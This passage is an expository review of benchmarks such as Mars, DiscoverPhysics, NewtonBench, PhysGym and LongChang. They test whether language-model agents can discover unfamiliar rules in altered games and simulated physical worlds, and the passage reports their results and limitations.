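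A designer could not answer the objection by giving every conceivable rule equal weight, because the no-free-lunch theorems would then apply. An agent in Alchemy can identify the potions' effects from three observations instead of five only because red and green potions have opposite effects in every chemistry. In a world where they did not, the same assumption would mislead the agent.

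## A survival game with its rules rearranged

A language model starts a new game with assumptions learned from text about the real world and other games. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) built worlds where many of these assumptions are false. They begin by quoting Hume on induction, then ask the practical question of whether an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar place from what happens there and act on them.

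### Crafter and its achievements

Mars is an altered version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent lives on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and sees only the 7 by 9 cells around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and survive attacks while it tries to unlock 22 achievements. Many depend on earlier ones. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires simpler tools and materials. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for every point of health it gains or loses.

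Researchers also report a score, which combines the success rates for all the achievements:

score = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives rare achievements more influence. Raising one success rate from 0 to 10 per cent multiplies (1 + score) by about 1.115, while raising it from 90 to 100 per cent multiplies it by only 1.005.

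In an earlier study, *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) changed the colours or numbers of objects in Crafter between training and testing but kept the rules the same. Standard agents performed poorly even with these changes. A tree still gave wood whatever its colour, whereas in Mars it may give stone.

### Three kinds of change

Terrain changes affect where materials lie and what happens when the agent walks on them. In one world, iron lies beside sand instead of stone. Survival changes affect creatures, food and drink, so cows shoot arrows and cannot be eaten, while eating a zombie restores health. Changes to task dependencies affect what the agent needs for each achievement. In one world, mining stone by hand gives a diamond, and a table requires two diamonds instead of two pieces of wood.

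That last world also reverses the usual order of progress, in which a stone pickaxe is a step towards an iron one. Grass gives wood, coal blocks give iron and diamond blocks give coal, so the agent can make an iron pickaxe quite early. Stone comes only from trees, which only an iron pickaxe can cut, so the agent cannot make a stone pickaxe until it has an iron one.

Random changes could easily make a game impossible. If cutting wood required a wooden pickaxe, for example, nobody could make the first pickaxe. Tang and colleagues used a search program to rule out such deadlocks. They also checked that the agent could reach every material and that the world would supply enough of each. If one event drained health or food, another had to restore it. Skilled Crafter players then tried the seven altered worlds chosen for the experiments, and after five episodes they earned rewards of 16 to 18.

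### The agents and their results

Two of the agents, PPO and DreamerV3, learned from reward. PPO is the algorithm that trained the simulated ant, and DreamerV3 learns a world model and uses it to improve its policy. Tang and colleagues trained both from scratch in each world, for a million steps each time. The results therefore show how well these agents can learn each world through long practice, but not how quickly they adapt to new rules.

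The other agents used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which received a written description of the screen. The team told it in the prompts that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's, but not which ones. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion adds reviews of recent events. A third agent keeps a skill library of plans that have succeeded. Induction from reflection, the team's own method, adds a library of rules. Whenever the agent completes or gives up on a subgoal, the model has to infer what the outcome shows about the game and write it down for later use. The last two agents had five episodes to build their libraries.

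The table gives mean rewards. It also includes a test from the paper's appendix, in which a DreamerV3 agent trained only in ordinary Crafter played the altered worlds.

| What changed | DreamerV3 trained in that world | DreamerV3 trained in Crafter | ReAct | Skill library | Induction from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
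| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Tasks | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival and tasks | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

An agent that dies has lost about 0.9 points through damage to its health, so a mean reward of 0.1 corresponds to roughly one achievement per life. PPO earned only 1.9 even in ordinary Crafter, but this is weak evidence of the game's difficulty because PPO ran with default settings. Stanić and colleagues had already raised its Crafter score from 4.6 to 10.3 per cent by tuning a few of them.

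Changing the rules did not always lower the score. DreamerV3 scored 15.9 per cent in the survival-and-tasks world and 14.2 per cent in ordinary Crafter, although its reward was lower in the altered world. A likely reason is that cutting a tree by hand in that world yields a diamond half the time. Collecting a diamond is normally the hardest achievement, and the score gives extra weight to hard achievements.

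The skill library did badly when task dependencies changed, because it could store the wrong explanation for a success. In one case the agent planned to get wood by mining a tree, but apparently mined grass by accident and got wood from that. The library then recorded mining a tree as a successful way to get wood. In the same world, the agent with the skill library earned 1.5, while ReAct, which kept no such library, earned 5.0.

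### What old knowledge costs

The two DreamerV3 columns help to separate the difficulty of a world from the effect of learning the wrong rules first. In the terrain world, an agent trained there earned 2.2 points less than an agent trained and tested in ordinary Crafter. The agent trained only in ordinary Crafter earned a further 4.0 points less, even though the rules for tools, food and creatures were the same. With all three kinds of change, the losses were 6.4 and 3.9 points. AdA trained on a huge variety of rules, but the Crafter-only agent trained on one set, and its training never required it to check whether those rules still held.

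GPT-4 also correctly answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about the ordinary game, Crafter. When Tang and colleagues added Crafter's usual rules to the prompt, ReAct's mean reward changed little in most worlds, but it fell from 5.0 to 1.8 in the world with changed task dependencies.

### Finding a rule and using it

An agent can fail in Mars either because it never discovers a rule or because it does not act on a rule it knows. To separate these causes, Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the true rules of the survival-and-tasks world. Its score rose from 1.3 to 9.2 per cent and its mean reward from 1.5 to 4.9, so much of the original failure came from not knowing the rules.

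When ReAct was given the rules of ordinary Crafter, it scored 11.6 per cent in that game and earned a reward of 7.9. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between the two worlds to the difficulty of applying rules that contradict common sense. The altered world itself may account for part of the gap, since DreamerV3 also earned less reward there after a million steps of practice. But the game logs contain clear failures to use a known rule. One agent worked out that a table requires two diamonds, then made a new plan that began with gathering more wood.

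Induction from reflection recovered only about 28 per cent of the true rules after five episodes, according to a comparison by GPT-4. At best, 68 per cent of the rules it produced were correct. Terrain rules were the easiest to recover and task dependencies the hardest.

Some rules stayed hidden because the agent never tried the action that would have revealed them. It assumed that mining a diamond required an iron pickaxe, so without one it left diamonds alone and never learned that mining them by hand gave coal. A prior can therefore go uncorrected because the agent, acting on it, avoids the evidence against it. Seeing the evidence did not always correct the agent either. When an agent mined a diamond by accident and received coal, it recorded that mining a diamond gives a diamond.

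In another case, an agent close to dying of thirst kept trying to drink from a lake, but drinking required a sapling. The agent noticed that nothing was happening but did not look for a missing condition.

### How far to trust the comparison

Each language-model agent played only nine trials per world, and the results varied widely. In the terrain world, the standard deviation was 3.7 for induction from reflection and 2.9 for the skill library. The skill library led by 1.5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.6, so the lead could easily be chance. ReAct's small lead over induction from reflection in the hardest world is also unconvincing. Where task dependencies changed, written rules had a much clearer advantage over the skill library alone, of 4.1 points with a standard error of about 1.2.

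Each combination of changes also had only one world. The survival-and-tasks world was much harder for GPT-4 than the terrain-and-tasks world, but another pair of worlds with the same kinds of changes might reverse that order.

ReAct and Reflexion were also limited to 3,896 tokens of history. Each screen description took 120 to 180 tokens, so they could keep at most about 30 screens in a game where an agent may need hundreds of steps. Some of their failures may therefore come from forgetting more than from poor inference.

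Mars also tests a limited kind of change. Its rules differ from what the agent expects, but they stay fixed while the agent is in that world. Some outcomes are random, such as stone yielding wood half the time, but their probabilities are fixed too. An agent that finds a true rule can therefore keep relying on it and never has to detect a change in the rules.

### Turning rules into checks

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, used the same worlds with GPT-4, five learning episodes and nine trials. Their agent also infers rules from experience, but it turns them into short computer programs that predict whether each action will succeed before the agent takes it. If the programs predict failure, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose another action, so it cannot simply ignore a rule it has learned.

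Across the seven altered worlds, this agent's mean reward was 6.7, compared with 5.5 for induction from reflection. Most of the gain came from the survival world, where it earned 13.8 instead of 7.7. In the three worlds with two kinds of change, it did no better than induction from reflection, and in the world with all three kinds, it earned only 1.3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules are too narrow to capture how several changes interact.

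Their further tests support the distinction between having a rule and using it. Without the learned rules, the agent's mean reward was 3.6. Putting the rules in its prompt raised this to 5.5, and using them to check its actions raised it to 6.7. When the researchers skipped the step that removes redundant or conflicting rules, the reward fell to 1.5, well below the result with no rules.

The checks treat every outcome as certain, although an action in Crafter may fail simply because a creature interrupts it. *One Life to Learn* (2025) addresses this problem by inferring a probabilistic program from unguided exploration, but it tested this on a reimplementation of Crafter and not on Mars. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) deals with mistaken beliefs about which items require which. Its agent uses reports of success and failure to edit an external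 record of those requirements directly, so the correction does not depend on self-correction by the language model.

### Newer models in other games

Language models have improved greatly since the Mars experiments. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent ones on 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch wins a promotion and hard work achieves nothing. Each agent played a game five or ten times and could carry information from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 improved by 23 points on a normalised scale between its early and late attempts. It averaged 61.0, compared with 53.5 for the top human result. The human peak was higher (84.3 compared with 80.1), but the researchers had selected the top players by their peaks.

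Writing down rules did not always help these newer models. With Kimi K3, an agent that kept complete records of earlier attempts averaged 48.0, while one that used Reflexion to extract lessons averaged 40.4. With Claude Opus 5, the two methods scored almost the same. An agent can write a rule that is broader than its evidence supports, and following the rule can then keep it from discovering the mistake. In a game about making gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and told itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record can reconsider what that failure meant.

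For the strongest models, the main difficulty has also shifted from using rules to finding them. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. They measured efficiency over the first five levels with a formula close to ARC-AGI-3's. Supplying the rules raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved all five levels in all 40 runs, so its difficulty had been almost entirely in finding the rules. The score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it could not use the rules well even when it had them.

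This does not show that Opus 5 would do equally well with the rules of Mars. A rule about paths on a grid may be unfamiliar, but unlike the rules of Mars, it does not contradict what the model has read many times, such as that trees give wood. Some agents in Learn2Play Bench still had trouble using what they had learned. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent discovered how to match guests to safe rooms, but then filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest without a safe room.

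## Discovering the physics of artificial universes

The agents in Mars met its altered rules while trying to stay alive, and they missed some because they never tried the right action. An agent whose only task is to find the rules can choose its actions to learn about them. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets language models this task in 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. The opening prompt describes the model as an expert physicist in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours. The agent therefore doesn't have to notice for itself that the physics is unusual, whereas it would have to in the 14 scenes of *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), each of which changes one familiar law.

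### How an agent investigates a world

The worlds that Wiemann and colleagues have published each contain 2 to 35 particles on a plane. The force between two particles may depend on their distance, on a property of each particle such as its mass, and sometimes on the time. In one world, the attraction weakens exponentially with distance. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and in a third, everything drifts steadily in one direction and is also subject to a central pull.

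The agent has up to 16 rounds. In a typical round it releases test particles, choosing where each one starts, how fast it moves and when to measure it. The simulator computes the paths and returns positions and velocities, adding random errors to the positions. These errors are about 5 per cent of the particles' normal spread. The agent can also propose a formula and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. At the end it submits a short explanation of the law and a computer program that predicts how particles will move. The submitted program can contain up to five constants for the evaluator to fit.

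### Prediction, explanation and the pass mark

Wiemann and colleagues score the prediction program and the explanation separately. They run the program on new particles, without noise, and divide its average squared error by the variance of the true paths. An error of 1 means that the predictions typically miss by as much as the particles spread out. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation out of 10 against a scheme that experts wrote for that world, and the researchers rescale the mark to between 0 and 1. In the world where attraction decays exponentially, full marks require the agent to identify the exponential decay, to put its length scale between 1 and 4 (the true value is 2), and to say which property produces the force and which resists it.

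A run passes if the prediction error is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 0.9. The researchers call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and the explanation threshold is stricter. Because the errors are squared, a law's predictions can be off by almost a third of the particles' spread and still pass, but the explanation can contain only a minor mistake.

The team tested eleven models, with five runs per world. The table shows six of them.

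| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt (%) | Worlds passed within five attempts (%) | Mean explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7 | 36.4 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.29 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 14.1 |

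These percentages mean that Opus 4.7 passed 29 of its 110 runs and GPT-5.5 about 24, so the gap between them on a single attempt could easily be chance. Opus passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, and in those 11 it passed slightly more than half of its runs. The five-attempt figures also overstate what an agent could achieve alone, because someone who knows the true law has to pick out the successful attempt.

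The researchers used default reasoning settings, which were high for Opus and medium for GPT-5.5, so both might score better with more reasoning. Relying on a single judge is a more serious limitation, especially since the judge belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model. The judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Opus's when the agents had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds. This is evidence against simple favouritism, but Wiemann and colleagues accept that it isn't conclusive.

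They also acknowledge that they curated the worlds, which are unusual but not new. Invisible matter, an ether, extra dimensions and exponentially fading forces all appear in the physics literature. A model trained on that literature may therefore succeed by recalling known alternatives to standard physics and testing which one fits. This takes real skill, but discovering a law that no physicist has considered would take more.

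### Good predictions with a poor explanation

GPT-5.5 predicted better than Opus but passed fewer worlds. On the 11 public worlds, it met the prediction threshold in 35 of 55 runs, compared with 25 for Opus. Since only about 24 of its runs passed across all 22 worlds, at least 11 of those 35 accurate runs must have given inadequate explanations. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a candidate law early and refine its constants instead of reconsidering the idea behind it. The transformer trained on orbits showed a similar gap, but researchers can read these agents' laws directly instead of having to infer them.

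An explanation can be true but inadequate. In one run, Qwen3.5 proposed that the force falls with the square of the distance, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10. The researchers had built this world on a fractional Laplacian, a modified version of the operator that relates a field to its sources, and the model had not recognised the modification. But on a plane, a fractional Laplacian with exponent one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The model's fitted constant was 0.17. If this world uses that exponent, the model found the correct force and missed only the theory behind it. The ordinary Laplacian gives a force proportional to 1/r on a plane, so an inverse-square force there is a sign of something unusual, which someone used to three-dimensional physics could easily overlook.

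An agent can also understand a law and still predict badly. In the world with an ordinary electrical attraction, GPT-5.5 identified the force in four of five runs but failed the prediction test. One test particle moves straight through the source, where the distance reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite force. The evaluator's simulator softens the force at very short distances, but one of the submitted programs did not, so it predicted that the particle would end up far off the map.

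### Does it help to choose the experiments?

To test whether the agents chose useful experiments, Wiemann and colleagues ran a version in which the test particles' starting conditions were random. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Both leading models did better with experiments they had chosen themselves, while open-source models did about equally well either way.

The two leading models also used additional rounds differently. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 had better explanations and lower errors than Opus. Beyond 4 rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations and pass rate stopped improving noticeably, although its prediction error continued to fall. Opus improved on all three measures as its budget grew, and its explanations were better than GPT-5.5's at 16 rounds. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5.5 does settle on a law early, because more data can improve the constants of a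 wrong formula without correcting its form.

Choosing experiments can also compensate for noise. In the world with the steady drift, Opus still explained the law well with 50 per cent noise. In one run it noticed that identical experiments had given very different results, and planned to repeat trials and average them. In the world with the exponentially fading force, explanation scores fell sharply once noise exceeded 20 per cent. That world has only 2 particles, compared with 26 in the other, so each experiment provides much less information.

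### A force that reverses with time

The oscillator world contains a fixed source and one moving particle. The strength of the force between them, called the coupling, follows

G(t) = G₀ cos(ωt + φ)

where G₀ is the greatest strength, ω sets how fast the coupling varies and φ sets where in its cycle it starts. When the cosine is positive the source attracts the particle, and when it is negative the source repels it. The force also falls in proportion to 1/r as the distance r grows. In this world φ is 0 and the cycle lasts 4 units of time, so attraction gives way to repulsion at time 1 and returns at time 3. Most models found this world the hardest of all, but Opus and GPT-5.5 did well in it. One GPT-5.5 run recovered both the length of the cycle and the strength of the force almost exactly.

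Opus succeeded in one run and failed in another that differed only in the random seed. Both runs began with a broad set of measurements. In the successful run, Opus noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell, so in the second round it measured them over much longer periods. In the third round it concluded that the force depended on time and used the fitting program to test this. The fit agreed with the data, and Opus submitted the correct law in the fourth round.

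In the failed run, the agent guessed from the earliest measurements that the force was proportional to 1/r, which was the correct dependence on distance. It then measured at very short times, where the change in the coupling was too small to detect. After its request for a fit failed because of an error, it probed still shorter times and submitted a constant law in the fifth round. In a third run, Opus submitted a constant law after the second round, leaving 14 of its 16 rounds unused.

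Short experiments are a sensible way to measure how a force depends on distance, because the particle barely moves, but a poor way to find out whether the force changes with time. For a slower oscillator with ω = 0.1 and φ = 0, a full cycle takes about 63 units of time. At t = 1 the coupling is G₀ cos(0.1), or 0.995 G₀, a fall of only 0.5 per cent. At t = 31 it is G₀ cos(3.1), or −0.999 G₀, and the attraction has become an almost equally strong repulsion. For short times the fractional fall is roughly (ωt)²/2, so at t = 0.1 it is only 0.005 per cent, a hundredth of the fall at t = 1.

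The agent sees positions rather than couplings, and the effect on positions is smaller still. Imagine a particle that starts at rest, with initial acceleration a, so far from the source that its distance hardly changes. The distance it travels is

constant law: at²/2

oscillating law: (a/ω²)(1 − cos ωt)

At t = 1 the distances predicted by the constant and oscillating laws differ by about 0.08 per cent. Even if the noise were only 5 per cent of the distance travelled, the agent would need to average about 3,600 repetitions to reduce the random error to the size of this difference. At t = 31 the constant law predicts a distance of about 480a and the oscillating law about 200a, so one noisy measurement would be enough to distinguish them.

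Repeating a short experiment therefore adds very little if the clock restarts at zero each time, because a thousand experiments that end at t = 1 cover only the first unit of the world's history. A short experiment can reveal the change if the simulator starts it at a later time. For example, a particle released at t = 31 would move away from the source at once. The agent would still have to vary the starting times, because experiments that began exactly one cycle apart would all show the same coupling.

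As in Mars, an agent's choice of data can keep it from finding evidence against a mistaken law. The agent in the failed run assumed that the law was constant, so it collected precise data about distance. It could have measured the world at a late time before submitting its law. But every experiment ends at some time, and if ω were 0.001, the coupling would have fallen by only 0.05 per cent at t = 31. An agent that stopped there would again have good reason to call it constant.

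### Evidence that agents explain away

Both leading models failed every time in some worlds. In one, 30 fixed particles belong to three hidden species with couplings of +1, +3 and −2, so one species repels while the others attract. In all ten runs, five per model, the agent submitted a law with the same coupling for every particle. In the world with ten invisible particles, neither model proposed in any run that anything invisible existed. GPT-5.5 attributed the extra pull to a smooth central trap or to movements of the visible particles, and Opus made the visible particles' pull stronger.

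Opus had sometimes found the relevant evidence and rejected it. Near the invisible particles, it measured accelerations 6.7 times as strong as the visible ones could produce, but attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In two runs of the three-species world, it inferred from the data that the particles had different couplings, then discarded this as overfitting. Caution about overfitting is often wise, and an agent has to dismiss some anomalies when there is real noise. But neither model tried the better response of releasing a particle close to a single source, which would have measured its coupling directly.

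Wiemann and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to classify the main cause of each failed prediction in the public worlds. Among GPT-5.5's 20 failures, 9 came from not considering the right kind of law and 8 from programs that mishandled close encounters. Opus's 30 failures were more varied. Eight came from experiments that couldn't distinguish the rival hypotheses, 6 from not considering the right kind of law, and 5 from programs that didn't match its own reasoning. Opus was judging its own failures, and each run could have only one main cause, so small differences between these counts mean little. The analysis also leaves out runs that predicted well but explained badly, where GPT-5.5's tendency to settle early would have been most visible.

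A broader study suggests that agents often disregard evidence even when they get the answer right. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) analysed agents' written reasoning in eight scientific domains. According to Wiemann and colleagues' summary, the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the records and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26 per cent. The second figure is harder to interpret, since an agent whose first hypothesis survives has nothing to revise. The first is more worrying, because an agent that finds the correct law while ignoring some of its evidence may owe its success to a prior that happened to suit that world. If the prior were wrong in another world, the same agent could ignore the evidence against it.

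### Altered textbook laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters the formulas of 12 familiar laws, including those for gravity, springs and radioactive decay. One change might turn a square into a cube or an addition into a multiplication. The easiest laws have one or two such changes and the hardest have between three and six. The benchmark contains 108 altered laws, each in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the inputs to the law and sees its output. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, such as an orbiting body, and the agent has to work backwards from the system's behaviour using other equations that the researchers supply.

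A task counts as solved if the agent finds the correct form of the equation, even if the constants are wrong. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, solved 72.9 per cent of tasks. In the simplest setting, it solved 92.4 per cent of tasks with the easiest laws and 83.3 per cent with the hardest. In the complex system, it solved 68.8 per cent with the easiest laws and 29.9 per cent with the hardest. Having to observe a law indirectly therefore hindered GPT-5 more than an unfamiliar formula did. DiscoverPhysics adds the difficulty that the agent may not know which variables or particles exist.

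NewtonBench also distinguishes fitting the data from finding the law. When the researchers added slight noise (a level of 0.0001) to the observations given to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, its rate of finding the correct equation fell by 13 to 15 per cent. More noise lowered the rate further, but the prediction errors of the submitted formulas stayed fairly stable, so many wrong formulas evidently fitted almost as well as the right one.

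Giving the agents a tool for running code had mixed effects. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 5.3 to 16.1 per cent, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 51.5 to 44.7 and GPT-5's from 72.9 to 69.6. GPT-4.1 used the tool mainly for arithmetic. Fitting functions made up 69 per cent of GPT-5-mini's code use, which may have led it to accept an adequate formula before considering others. Zheng and colleagues caution that this evidence is only correlational. The pattern resembles GPT-5.5's behaviour in DiscoverPhysics, where more rounds improved the fit but changed the explanation little.

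### Taking away the labels

Unlike NewtonBench, which changes the laws of physics, *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real laws and varies how much the agent knows about the experiment. It turns 97 physics problems into simulations in which the agent sets some quantities, observes another and looks for the equation connecting them. The agent may run up to 100 experiments. At the first level, it can read the full description of the problem. Each further level removes some of this information, and by the fourth, even a variable name such as "m" for mass has become "var_1".

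| Information available | Gemini-2.5-flash solved (%) | o4-mini solved (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved (%) | Experiments per o4-mini success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem text, variable descriptions and names | 66.0 | 62.9 | 22.7 | 7.2 |
| Variable descriptions and names | 49.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 | 12.6 |
| Variable names only | 36.1 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 13.9 |
| Anonymous variables | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.4 | 20.1 |

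The equations are identical in every row, so the decline measures how much the models relied on recognising the physics. At the first level, an agent can in principle derive the equation without any experiments. At the fourth, it must rely almost entirely on the data. The two stronger models solved less than half as many problems there as at the first level. With ten or more variables, they solved problems only when they had the full description.

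The agents did experiment more when they knew less. However, when o4-mini succeeded at the fourth level, it used only a fifth of the available experiments on average, and the problems it solved were presumably among the easier ones. A model sometimes solved a problem when given little information but failed it when given more, perhaps because the description suggested the wrong equation. All these models date from 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

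Prior knowledge mostly helps an agent in PhysGym, because the laws there are real, but it can mislead the agent in DiscoverPhysics. An agent cannot tell from its prior knowledge alone which situation it is in, so in both it matters that the agent is willing to run an experiment that might refute its favourite hypothesis.

### Carrying experience to another task

The agents in these tests normally start each world from scratch. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let them learn from earlier attempts without changing the model's weights. One language model runs experiments, and another compares the first model's successes and failures and writes down reusable skills and common mistakes. The most useful entries go into the first model's prompt for later attempts.

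With these notes, Claude Sonnet 5's mean explanation score in the oscillator world rose from 0.52 to 0.85. In circle, another DiscoverPhysics world, where a ring of particles surrounds a central one, it rose from 0.58 to 0.92. These large gains don't show that the agent became better at investigating unfamiliar laws, because it apparently built up its notes from other attempts at the same world, and they could have contained much of the answer. In the oscillator world, simply retrieving records of old attempts raised the score to 0.82. In the circle world the old records did not help, so distilling them into skills must have mattered there.

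Chandra and colleagues also tested transfer between different tasks in Interphyre, their own collection of physics puzzles. In each puzzle the agent places a red ball to start a chain of collisions that achieves a goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 11 per cent of cases on a level with a catapult when it experimented without notes. Skills distilled from three easier levels raised this to 44 per cent, although the agent had never attempted the catapult level. The researchers also report gains from transfer in DiscoverPhysics.

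The notes from practice on the catapult itself include advice about how to experiment. In one case, the agent dropped the red ball from a height of −0.5, and the catapult threw a green ball to 4.78, beyond the target at 3.50. When the agent dropped the red ball from a height of 0, the green ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. A smooth relationship would not usually produce so large a jump, and the advice in the notes was to try the midpoint instead of adjusting the height in small steps. With a drop from −0.25, the green ball landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed. Such notes also helped GPT-6 Astra, whose success rates on the two hardest levels rose from 6 to 100 per cent and from 0 to 76 per cent.

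All the Interphyre levels share the same mechanics, so they test transfer to new tasks under unchanged physical laws. If the laws changed, advice to bisect when a small change has a large effect could still apply, but a record of which height throws the ball furthest could not. The agents also need notes that suit the task. On a level about two colliding balls, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 50 per cent of cases with its own notes for that level, 12 per cent with no notes, and 9 per cent with notes of similar length from another level.

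## Noticing altered physics without being told

The agents in DiscoverPhysics knew from the prompt that the physics might be strange. A scientist who gets an unexpected result has no such warning, and has to notice that something is odd before asking why. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, a preprint from October 2026, tests this earlier step with a framework called LongChang. It puts language models in a simulated room with the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn". The models get no other task, and no hint that any physical law may differ from the usual ones.

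### A room with one law changed

The room contains balls and boxes, and in some scenes coloured floor tiles. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics and serves as a control. Each of the other 14 has one law altered for the whole run. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, so a ball with four times the mass gains speed half as fast. In others, balls swap colours when they touch, or a green ball copies the velocity of a red one 12 seconds after somebody launches it.

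Some of these laws have no visible effect until the explorer runs the right experiment. In one scene, every third separate contact between the red and blue balls throws both of them upwards, so an explorer that makes them collide twice sees nothing unusual. In another, gravity swings 30 per cent above and below its normal strength every six seconds. A ball resting on the floor looks the same throughout, so the explorer would have to drop balls at different moments and compare how they fall.

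The model reads positions and motions as text and takes one action per turn, for up to 100 turns. It can wait, mark a spot on the floor, or push, throw, pick up, carry or release an object. It can also design apparatus by describing solid parts and the joints and springs that connect them. Another language model checks that the design is physically valid, and the apparatus then appears in the room and returns readings. One explorer built a pendulum to test whether gravity was tilted. GPT-6 Astra built a flat weighing pan, found that the red ball drifted off it, and added walls.

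### Two conditions for a discovery

At the end of the run, the explorer writes a report, and another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compares it with the true law and the full record of the run. To count as a discovery, the report must state the law correctly, including which objects the law affects, what triggers it and any constants the explorer could have measured. The recorded experiments must also support every claim at the level of certainty the explorer gives it. The report may include only interpretations already written in the explorer's notes, so the explorer cannot present an accident as a planned test.

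These conditions are strict. In the scene where red balls attract each other, one report established that the tested balls attracted each other, but not how the force varied with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. This did not count as a discovery, although the explorer had plainly noticed something unusual. The discovery rate therefore understates how often models notice an anomaly, which the preprint does not report separately.

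### Twelve models

The published percentages correspond to three runs per scene, or 42 runs per model in the altered scenes. Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs, or 16.7 per cent. The other 11 models made none.

| Model | Law correct (%) | Claims supported (%) | Control reports rejected (of 3) | Mean turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0 | 97.6 | 0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 85.8 |
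| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1 | 0 | 2 | 42.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 3 | 91.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 87.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 36.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 0 | 3 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 38.1 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 2.4 | 1 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 45.6 |

Astra stated the law correctly in 8 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 7, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the check on evidence. Astra passed that check in 41 runs and Opus in none.

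A report can pass this test with only ordinary, well-documented observations. GPT-5.6 Luna passed in 38.1 per cent of runs without finding a single law. A report fails if even one of its claims lacks support, so reports with more claims are at a disadvantage. If each claim independently had a 95 per cent chance of being supported, a report with 10 claims would pass 60 per cent of the time and one with 40 claims only 13 per cent. Opus explored for more than twice as long as Astra and may have made more claims. That can't fully explain why Opus never passed, because the two MiMo models also never passed and they explored for about as long as Astra.

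The choice of judge is a bigger worry, because the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from OpenAI, as do the two models with the highest rates of supported claims. Those two models may be more careful about evidence, or the judge may more readily accept the way they write reports. The LongChang team used no human annotation, so no person has checked the verdicts. Until a judge from another developer has marked the same reports, the near tie between Astra and Opus on correct laws seems more trustworthy than the gap on evidence.

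### A ball that starts moving by itself

In one scene, a constant force drives the red ball north. Pushing or throwing any movable object pauses the force for ten seconds, and then the ball starts moving again.

Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test when the red ball began to move. It postponed the test, measured the delay before the red ball restarted, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would reset that delay. These checks led it to the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash started with the same scene and prompt and saw a similar restart, but continued its planned tests and did not explain the movement.

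Astra at first drew the wrong conclusion in this scene. The red ball stopped after a push, as anyone would expect, and this normal-looking result led Astra to infer that no lasting force was acting.

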